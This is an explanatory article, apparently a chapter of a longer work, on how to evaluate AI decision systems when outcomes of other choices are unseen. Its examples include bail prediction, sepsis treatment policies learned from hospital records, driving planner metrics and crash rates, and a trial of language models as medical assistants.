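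Suppose that doctors tested 400 of 1,000 patients for a disease, and that a network would also have tested 50 of the other 600. With a penalty of 9 for a missed case and 1 for a needless test, the extra tests would reduce the total penalty by 450 if all 50 patients were ill and increase it by 50 if none were. The tests are worthwhile if more than five of the 50 are ill, which we can't tell from the records. An evaluator who assumed that every untested patient was healthy would count all 50 tests as mistakes.

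In other cases the outcomes are all there, but comparing them is misleading. A confounder is something that affected both the decision and the outcome, such as how ill a patient was:

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

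The treated patients died almost twice as often, although the treatment reduced deaths in both groups. An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can compare equally ill patients, and will find that treating all 2,000 people would lead to 450 deaths and treating none would lead to 600. But if the doctors judged severity without recording it, the analyst has only the last row, and a network trained on it would learn to withhold the treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder, so evaluators have to ask people who know how doctors make the decision.

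### Judges with different release rates

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail, is the best-known attempt to deal with selective labels. It used court records from New York City, where the law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, and its main measure of "crime" was failure to appear. The model was a large collection of decision trees, but the method also works for neural networks because it requires only a risk score for each defendant from the model.

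Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of those released fail to return. Strict judges release 800 of a similar 1,000, and 125 fail to return. The evaluator takes the 900 defendants released by the lenient judges and treats the 100 that the model scores as riskiest as if they had been jailed. If 50 of those 100 failed to return, 100 failures remain among the other 800, compared with 125 for the strict judges.

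This comparison requires no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the model chooses only among defendants whose outcomes are known. However, it evaluates a lenient judge followed by a model, rather than the model alone, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

In one of the study's simulations, the model's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The second figure requires more assumptions than our example did, because cutting jailing by that much means releasing many people whom the judges had jailed, and the records don't show how those people would have behaved if released.

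The comparison also assumes that judges care only about the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a judge jails a man because she thinks he will attack his wife, though he would certainly have returned to court. If only failure to appear counts, she has made a mistake, and a model that releases him looks better. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other aims judges might have. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. Such checks can't cover aims that the records don't capture, such as not wanting to separate a mother from her baby. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes a more explicit approach, which counts detention itself as a harm, along with missed hearings and new crimes.

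Statisticians are still working on selective labels. According to D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues have improved on evaluators' earlier rules of thumb and demonstrated their methods in a real criminal justice setting. The problem is hardest when a judge saw something that the records leave out, such as how the defendant behaved in court. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values for certain measures of loss. It gives a single estimate only by assuming that the recorded facts account for whose outcomes are missing, and that every kind of person had some chance of having an outcome on record.

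### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

A bail hearing involves one main decision, but a patient in intensive care may need a new one every few hours. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Doctors treat the infection and support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts the hospital mortality of septic shock, the most severe form, at over 40%, and notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors was still in dispute.

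In 2018, researchers led from Imperial College London published the "AI Clinician", which learned a treatment policy from the records of past patients. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and sorted each period's measurements into one of 750 states. They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, giving 25 possible treatments. For every state and treatment, they used the records to estimate how likely a patient was to move to each of the other states. An algorithm then searched for the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state. Surviving for 90 days earned a reward of 100, and dying earned −100.

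The resulting policy is a table with one recommendation for each state. Other researchers have since trained deep networks to do the same job, but Yu and Huang (2023) write in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that evaluating these networks is still a severe problem.

One way to evaluate such a policy is to simulate patients with the estimated probabilities. The system's developers checked their simulation by having it follow the clinicians' own policy (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). The simulation predicted mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This match supports the simulation's estimates for treatments that clinicians usually chose. It provides much less evidence about treatments they seldom chose, and a new policy is only interesting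 if it recommends some of those.

### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from records of another. The most common methods use importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have recommended. Let $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ be the probability that clinicians choose treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_e(a \mid s)$ the same probability under the new policy. If patient $n$ goes through $T_n$ decisions and ends with a reward of $R_n$, the estimated value of the new policy is

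$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

This is simple for a single decision. Suppose clinicians give a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, and 15 of the 20 survive. To evaluate a policy of always giving the drug, the analyst assigns each treated patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the estimate is 15 × 5/100 = 0.75, which is the survival rate among the treated patients.

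For a series of decisions, a record's weight is the product of its weights at each step. Suppose a policy recommends one treatment in every state, and clinicians choose that treatment half the time. Over ten steps, the chance that a patient's whole record matches the policy is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 20 of 20,000 records match. Each of those 20 records gets a weight of 1,024, and the other 19,980 get a weight of zero. If four of the 20 patients died, the estimated mortality is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If the clinicians had agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each step, about 7,000 records would match. For this reason, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice.

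The number of matching records also varies by chance. If 25 matched instead of 20, and 20 of those patients survived, the formula would give an impossible survival rate of 20 × 1,024/20,000, or 102%. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the total weight instead of $N$, so the estimate becomes 20/25, or 80%. This estimate is more stable but biased in small samples. The AI Clinician's developers used this version, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

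When the weights are unequal, counting the matching records gives too favourable a picture. The effective sample size is a better guide:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

Twenty records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 20. If ten records have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is only 3.6. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated one sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, and the effective sample size was a few dozen.

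### What the critics found

In a 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues built a similar system from the records of 19,275 patients and tried several ways of evaluating it. The unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the whole range of possible rewards (−100 to 100). A simulation gave a stable estimate of about 70 for the policy's value, which was far too high. Because later rewards counted for less, saving every patient would be worth only about 50 for a stay of average length. A weighted method that also used a model of the outcomes made the learned policy look better than the physicians' own, but the advantage disappeared with a weighted method that used no such model.

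The recommendations were unstable too. When the researchers sorted the measurements into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. Learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so an algorithm with no examples of minimal treatment may estimate that it works better.

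Jeter and colleagues noticed something similar in the AI Clinician's published results. The developers had repeated the whole procedure 500 times, and in most repetitions a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the clinicians did. To see how this can happen, suppose that 50 of 100 patients are critically ill, and that all 50 receive drugs and 20 die. The other 50 are mildly ill. Half of them receive no drugs, and one in 25 dies whether treated or not. Mortality under the clinicians is then 22%. Only the 25 untreated, mildly ill patients have records that match a policy of never giving drugs, so weighted importance sampling estimates that policy's mortality at 4%. The estimate leaves out how the critically ill patients would fare without drugs, because all of them were treated.

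The critics argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in the same way, by differing from the clinicians in difficult cases. They also objected to summarizing the data in four-hour periods. If a patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one period, the summary may show a patient with normal blood pressure who received the drug. The algorithm could then learn to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. The version that Jeter and colleagues built recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

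Komorowski and colleagues replied that this version used different patients and a different model, and that one patient proves little, which is fair. They accepted that four-hour time steps are coarse. On the main point, they agreed that weighted importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. But they denied that this explains the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended higher vasopressor doses than clinicians gave on average.

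That reply shows that the AI Clinician did not score well just by withholding drugs. It doesn't address the broader criticism, since a policy that recommends more of a drug than the dying patients received also avoids being evaluated on those patients. The developers added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment. This is little overlap for a long series of decisions. If clinicians matched a policy 5% of the time at each of ten steps, only about one complete record in ten trillion would match it throughout.

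Komorowski and two of his co-developers also co-wrote both papers by Gottesman and colleagues, so they knew about these problems. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses to patients. Some later researchers have abandoned this kind of evaluation. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) reports no off-policy estimates for its sepsis policy, because an obviously bad policy could score very well.

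### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision, when to add a second vasopressor. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin. The model had two possible actions each hour, to start vasopressin or not, instead of 25 every four hours. The reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

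The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug at lower doses of norepinephrine. The rule's expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was higher than that of the clinicians' decisions. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded confounders, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

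The result depended on some technical choices. When the researchers gave later rewards slightly less weight, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was compatible with no effect. The results were also not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods or weighted every part of the reward equally. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

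Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on new patients, and they say that hospitals should not use it at the bedside without more rigorous assessment in randomised trials. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. Past records don't show whether doctors would follow a new policy's advice, but other researchers have studied how doctors respond to this kind of advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a tool for clinicians built on a version of the AI Clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how such advice influences treatment.

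### Checks to ask for

An evaluator should first check how much the old and new policies overlap, especially for the sickest patients. In the vasopressin study, the rule and the clinicians both gave the drug to 2,362 patients, but they started it in the same hour for only 14% of them. For most patients who would have received vasopressin only under the rule, the records contain no example of the treatment the rule recommends, so the estimate depends on other patients who seemed similar.

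Any report of this kind should give the effective sample size alongside the number of patients, because the number of patients can be very misleading. If a study doesn't give the effective sample size, wide intervals are a warning that it may be small. For the 628 patients whom Kalimouttou and colleagues had set aside from the original Californian hospitals, the estimated gain in reward was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. Because that interval includes zero, the results for those patients alone don't establish whether the rule was better or worse than the clinicians.

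Hidden causes need a calculation of how strong they would have to be to explain the result. The E-value, which the vasopressin study reports, is the smallest such strength. For a risk ratio $RR$ below 1,

$$E=\frac{1}{RR}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{RR}\left(\frac{1}{RR}-1\right)}$$

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio reasonably approximates the risk ratio, so an odds ratio of 0.81 becomes a risk ratio of 0.9 and the E-value is 1.46. A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole association if it made care 1.46 times as likely to agree with the rule and death 1.46 times less likely. By the same formula, a hidden factor with effects of about 1.27 could make the result statistically insignificant. Neither size of effect is very large. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, and Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that earlier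 vasopressin may partly be a sign of closer attention.

The researchers also looked for effects where there should be none. For example, agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered period. This test could reveal a fault in the analysis, but it would probably miss a confounder such as closer attention, which should not affect whether a death falls in an odd or even period.

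Finally, the evaluation should include simple policies. Never treating and treating at random are known to be bad, so a method that ranks them above the clinicians can't be trusted to rank other policies. A sensible rule that a doctor could remember is a harder test, since a complicated policy should do better than that to justify its complexity. Kalimouttou and colleagues tried three such rules, including one that started vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and all three had higher odds of death than the clinicians' decisions. But the learned rule typically started the drug at less than a third of that dose, so the comparison favours the learned rule if starting early helps. The closest the study came to testing a simple early rule was a check for false effects that started vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock for everyone.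 Its odds ratio for death was 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30, which gives no sign that starting early helps regardless of the patient's condition. Comparing the learned rule with one that starts at a norepinephrine dose of 0.2, the learned rule's median, would show whether the other variables in the model add anything.

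## Four ways of scoring the decisions of a driving system

A recording of a car journey, like a hospital record, doesn't show what would have happened after a different decision. Evaluators of driving systems therefore measure how closely a system copies a human driver, ask people to rate its planned paths, let it drive in a simulator, or put it on the road and count crashes. These measures sometimes rank the same systems in opposite orders.

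### Distance from the human driver

The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses where the car should go, and its output is a list of positions for the next few seconds. In open-loop testing, the planner receives recorded data and the evaluator compares its planned path with the one the human driver took. The plan never controls the car, as *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a large benchmark of this kind, specifies. A common score is the average distance error over $T$ moments,

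$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_t-x_t\rVert$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the planned position and $x_t$ the human driver's.

Suppose a large box lies in the middle of a wide, empty road. The human driver passed it on the left. One plan passes it on the right at the same speed, and another drives straight into it.

| Plan | Metres to the left after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds | Average distance error |
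|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left, like the human | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0 m |
| Pass on the right | 0, −1, −2, −1, 0 | 1.6 m |
| Hit the box | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 m |

The crash has half the error of the safe plan, and training on distances can make this problem worse. If half of all drivers pass on the left and half on the right, a plan that picks a side has an average squared error of 8 at the third second (0 half the time and 16 the other half). Driving into the box has a squared error of 4 every time, so a network that minimises squared error will learn to drive into the box.

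Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) show a similar case from real data in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. A planner chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, but got a low open-loop score. They also built a small network that received only the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route. It got the best open-loop score of all the planners they tested, even though it had no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. Human drivers continue along their lane most of the time, so a planner can predict them well without being able to avoid other road users.

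A low distance error therefore shows that a planner imitates human drivers, which is useful for simulating background traffic. It is weak evidence that the planner makes good decisions.

### Ratings of planned paths

If several paths are acceptable, an evaluator can ask people to rate more than one. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WOD-E2E* for a dataset from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company they work for. The dataset contains 4,021 recordings of unusual situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. When the researchers tried their method of finding such situations on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters kept 0.1% of the miles and human reviewers kept about 30% of those.

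For each rated recording, labellers picked the moment when the car had to make an important decision. A neural network proposed up to 64 paths from that moment. Software sorted the paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes and took a varied sample, usually of fewer than 12. The raters then chose three paths, at least one of which had to show good driving.

Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when a path had several faults. These ratings are output preferences, but the deductions also work as a penalty table that Waymo set. By default, a safety violation loses as many points as two minor faults, whether it is a near miss or a collision. Many pedestrians would probably want safety violations to count for much more relative to minor faults.

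The raters could also see how other road users moved after the decision. This helped them spot collisions but gave them information the planner could not have had. If a cyclist unexpectedly swerved, a path that had looked reasonable beforehand could lose points, much as Baron and Hershey's students marked down the physician whose patient died. The cyclist's recorded movements also don't change in response to the proposed path.

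To score a new plan, Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares it with the three rated paths. (It does this by geometry, so there is no preference model to train.) Around each rated path is a rectangle of tolerance, which at 11 metres per second or faster extends 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At lower speeds it shrinks to as little as half that size. If $s$ is the path's rating, $\Delta$ the plan's distance from it and $\tau$ the tolerance in each direction, the path contributes

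$$s\times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right\}}$$

A plan inside the rectangle gets the full rating, and one at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it. The evaluator takes the highest of the three contributions at three seconds and at five seconds, averages the two, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

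Suppose the raters gave 10 to passing the box on the left, 9 to passing it on the right and 2 to hitting it. At three seconds, the right-hand plan gets 9. By five seconds all the paths have come back together, so it gets 10, for an average of 9.5. The plan that hits the box gets 2 and then 10, for an average of 6. The plans are now in the right order, but 6 is strangely high for a collision, because the score uses only two moments and one of them is after the crash.

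The correction also depends on which paths the raters chose. If all three had passed on the left, the right-hand plan would score about 5.0 and the crash at least 5.5. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a plan that ran between two rated manoeuvres received the minimum score of 4, the same as a plan that turned right when every rated path turned left. A low score can therefore mean that a plan is bad or that nobody rated anything like it.

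Across 19 systems submitted to Waymo's benchmark, the rater score agreed only roughly with the distance error. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a larger error than many and one of the highest rater scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that distance alone is not enough. They also show that the rater score rises from 7.14 to 7.39 as they add features, such as extra cameras, that ought to help a planner in rare situations. This is reasonable support for the rater score, but they did not test whether systems with higher scores have fewer collisions when they drive.

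One system trained by reinforcement learning to raise the rater score reached 7.99, while another trained to reduce the distance error reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of reward, although the two systems also learned from different data. Differences between leading systems have since remained small. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists scores of 7.84 and 7.86 among the ten best published results. The final score averages eleven kinds of situation with equal weight, so a gap of 0.02 could hide a serious weakness in one of them, such as situations with cyclists.

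### Driving in a simulator

In closed-loop testing, the planner controls a simulated car, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A planner that drifts 20 centimetres to the left has to plan its next move from there, even if no human driver in its training data was ever in that position.

Dauner and colleagues ran planners through 1,118 traffic scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, each lasting 15 seconds. The closed-loop score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, comfort, speed and the time left before a possible collision. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces the score to zero for that scenario. The open-loop score measures how far the planned path and direction differ from the human driver's over eight seconds.

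| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, ignores other traffic | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned changes after two seconds | 84 | 92 |

For the first six planners, the correlation between the open-loop and closed-loop scores is −0.92. The sample is small, and the researchers built two of the planners themselves, but they also tested the effect of changing one setting at a time. When they made the rule-based IDM planner accelerate more gently, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

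PDM-Hybrid shows even more clearly that a system's open-loop score can improve without any change in its driving. It adds a network to PDM-Closed that adjusts the planned positions after the first two seconds to look more like a human driver's. This doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but the simulated car drove exactly as before because it follows only the first two seconds of each plan.

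The simulator has its own faults. In one version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and may drive into a car that isn't where the human driver was. In the version shown in the table, they react, but they follow the same simple rules as the IDM planner and are unrealistically passive. All the planners receive perfect information about their surroundings, so the test leaves out mistakes in reading camera images. PDM-Closed also chooses its actions with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own score. It never changes lanes, partly because its attempts often ended in collisions, which lower the score heavily.

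A later report on the same benchmark, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also found that learned planners did well in open-loop tests but struggled in closed-loop ones. It warns that simulated traffic built on IDM's assumptions may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. Learned planners may have improved a lot since then, so these results are better evidence about the two measures than about which kind of planner is best today.

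Some newer benchmarks still don't use closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, which Xu and colleagues describe, simulates a plan and checks it for collisions and progress, but the other road users don't react. Its score also penalises leaving the road, even though leaving it can be the right decision in an emergency. Waymo's dataset remains open-loop because simulating cameras realistically takes too much computing power. For now, a closed-loop test can show that a planner's small errors build up into dangerous ones. A high score on such a test shows that the planner copes with the simulator's traffic, which may behave quite differently from real traffic.

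### Crashes per mile

Crash records measure consequences that people care about, in real traffic. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025. The researchers work for Waymo. According to a company post that Awan (2026) reprinted in *Waymo research*, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study.

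| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag going off | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

These figures include crashes regardless of fault, and compare Waymo with people driving in the same places at the same times. Timing matters because Waymo's taxis drive a lot at night, when human crash rates are highest. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as average drivers in those areas. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be roughly 69% to 75%. The adjustment is fair, but it changes the result enough that readers should know which comparison a figure uses.

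An earlier study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), separated crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a check from outside Waymo, by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation. The preprint compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, because US law does not require companies to publish it.

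| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

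The overall reduction of 68% is well established for these cars and places. The data for cyclists are compatible with anything from a large reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about the same, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

### Crashes that people don't report

More than half of US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that some drivers keep quiet to avoid higher insurance premiums. But until mid-2025, companies like Waymo had to report almost any contact to the government, even if it was minor. After the researchers removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 recorded crashes, or 7.4 per million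 miles. The human rate in police records was 4.06, so comparing the two rates directly would have made Waymo look 83% worse than human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 crashes as reportable, including doubtful cases.

Such judgments are subjective, but they would have to be wrong about 139 of Waymo's 308 discarded crashes to erase its advantage. That would bring its total to 203 crashes, which would match the human rate. Among all the companies' crashes that the researchers judged unreportable, 16% had records that mentioned police involvement. Adding back 16% of Waymo's discarded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but an error large enough to remove it seems unlikely.

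Waymo's own studies have dealt with unreported human crashes in other ways, such as estimating how many there are or counting only severe crashes, which people almost always report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage and can include companies that don't publish theirs. But this method can't be used to determine whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

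Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road is harder. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in this period, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorway miles and crashes from the human data. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because nobody had mileage by speed limit. The human data for San Francisco also included Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate.

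### Miles needed for a claim about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet has to drive a long way before its record shows much about its safety. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet that crashed at the human rate would also have had none about a third of the time.

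If $\lambda$ is the human rate per mile and fatal crashes are independent, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For this to be below 5%, we need

$$n>\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}=\frac{3.0}{22\times10^{-9}}\approx 136\text{ million miles}$$

If a fleet drives 136 million miles without a fatal crash, that is therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. With one fatal crash it takes about 215 million miles, and with two about 286 million. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, so by this calculation the conclusion would hold if its cars had been involved in one fatal crash, but not two. Crashes count regardless of fault, because the human figure includes everyone involved.

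These thresholds apply once the results are in. A company planning ahead needs enough miles to have a good chance of showing an improvement, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out that this number depends on how large the true difference is. For a four-in-five chance, a fleet needs about 290 million miles if its true rate is 80% below the human rate, about 880 million if it is 50% below, and more than 6 billion if it is 20% below.

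All of these figures depend on the human rate. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to the post Awan reprinted, so a fleet in Boston would need 8.4 times as many miles as one in Memphis to support the same claim. Waymo says fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. Its 90% reduction in serious or fatal injuries doesn't establish a lower rate of fatal crashes, because nearly all crashes in that group could be non-fatal.

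### Good decisions or a safe vehicle

The crash rate of driverless taxis depends on the network's decisions, but also on the sensors, the brakes, the remote staff who assist the cars, and the company's choice of where to operate. The rate is an average over miles driven during several years with many versions of the software, so it may not fit the newest version.

Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the car. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 involved an empty taxi, with nobody inside to be hurt. This is a real benefit, but it comes from having no driver in the car rather than from better driving.

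Rear-end collisions give some evidence about the driving itself. If Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers only because they used easier roads, both kinds of rear-end collision, hitting the vehicle in front and being hit from behind, should have been less frequent by about the same percentage. But Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front at a rate 91% lower than human drivers, and were hit from behind at a rate only 40% lower. The 91% figure is based on two crashes, so its size is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the system brakes in time and keeps its distance. The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to good planning and how much to good sensors and fast reactions.

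A crash rate also leaves out other problems. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may rarely hit anything but still hold up a bus or an ambulance. The raters' deductions for needless braking and the simulator's score for progress capture some of this delay.

A single crash also does not show that a decision was bad. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a collision in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. To judge the car's decisions, investigators would have to establish when its sensors could first have detected the child, how likely a child was to step out there, and how much a lower speed would have reduced the expected harm.

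## Trials with patients, clinicians and the public

A network may recommend the right test for the patient with a 30% risk, but she won't get it if her clinician dismisses the alert. Past records can't show how often this would happen. In a trial, researchers randomly choose who gets a system, then compare the decisions and outcomes of the groups with and without it.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers lose this protection if they compare only the cases in which people followed the advice. Clinicians might, for example, follow the advice mostly in easy cases, which tend to end well anyway. Researchers therefore usually do an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the system. It measures the effect of providing the system, which may be smaller than the effect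 of following its advice every time.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. They agreed on the best action for each scenario, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

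The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each handled up to two scenarios as though they were at home. Some had to consult one of three language models. A control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Chose the best action when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
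|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Whichever of these models they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose actions just as well and named conditions better. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people with a model named one, a little under half of the control group would have.

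Participants often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when given the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

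The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

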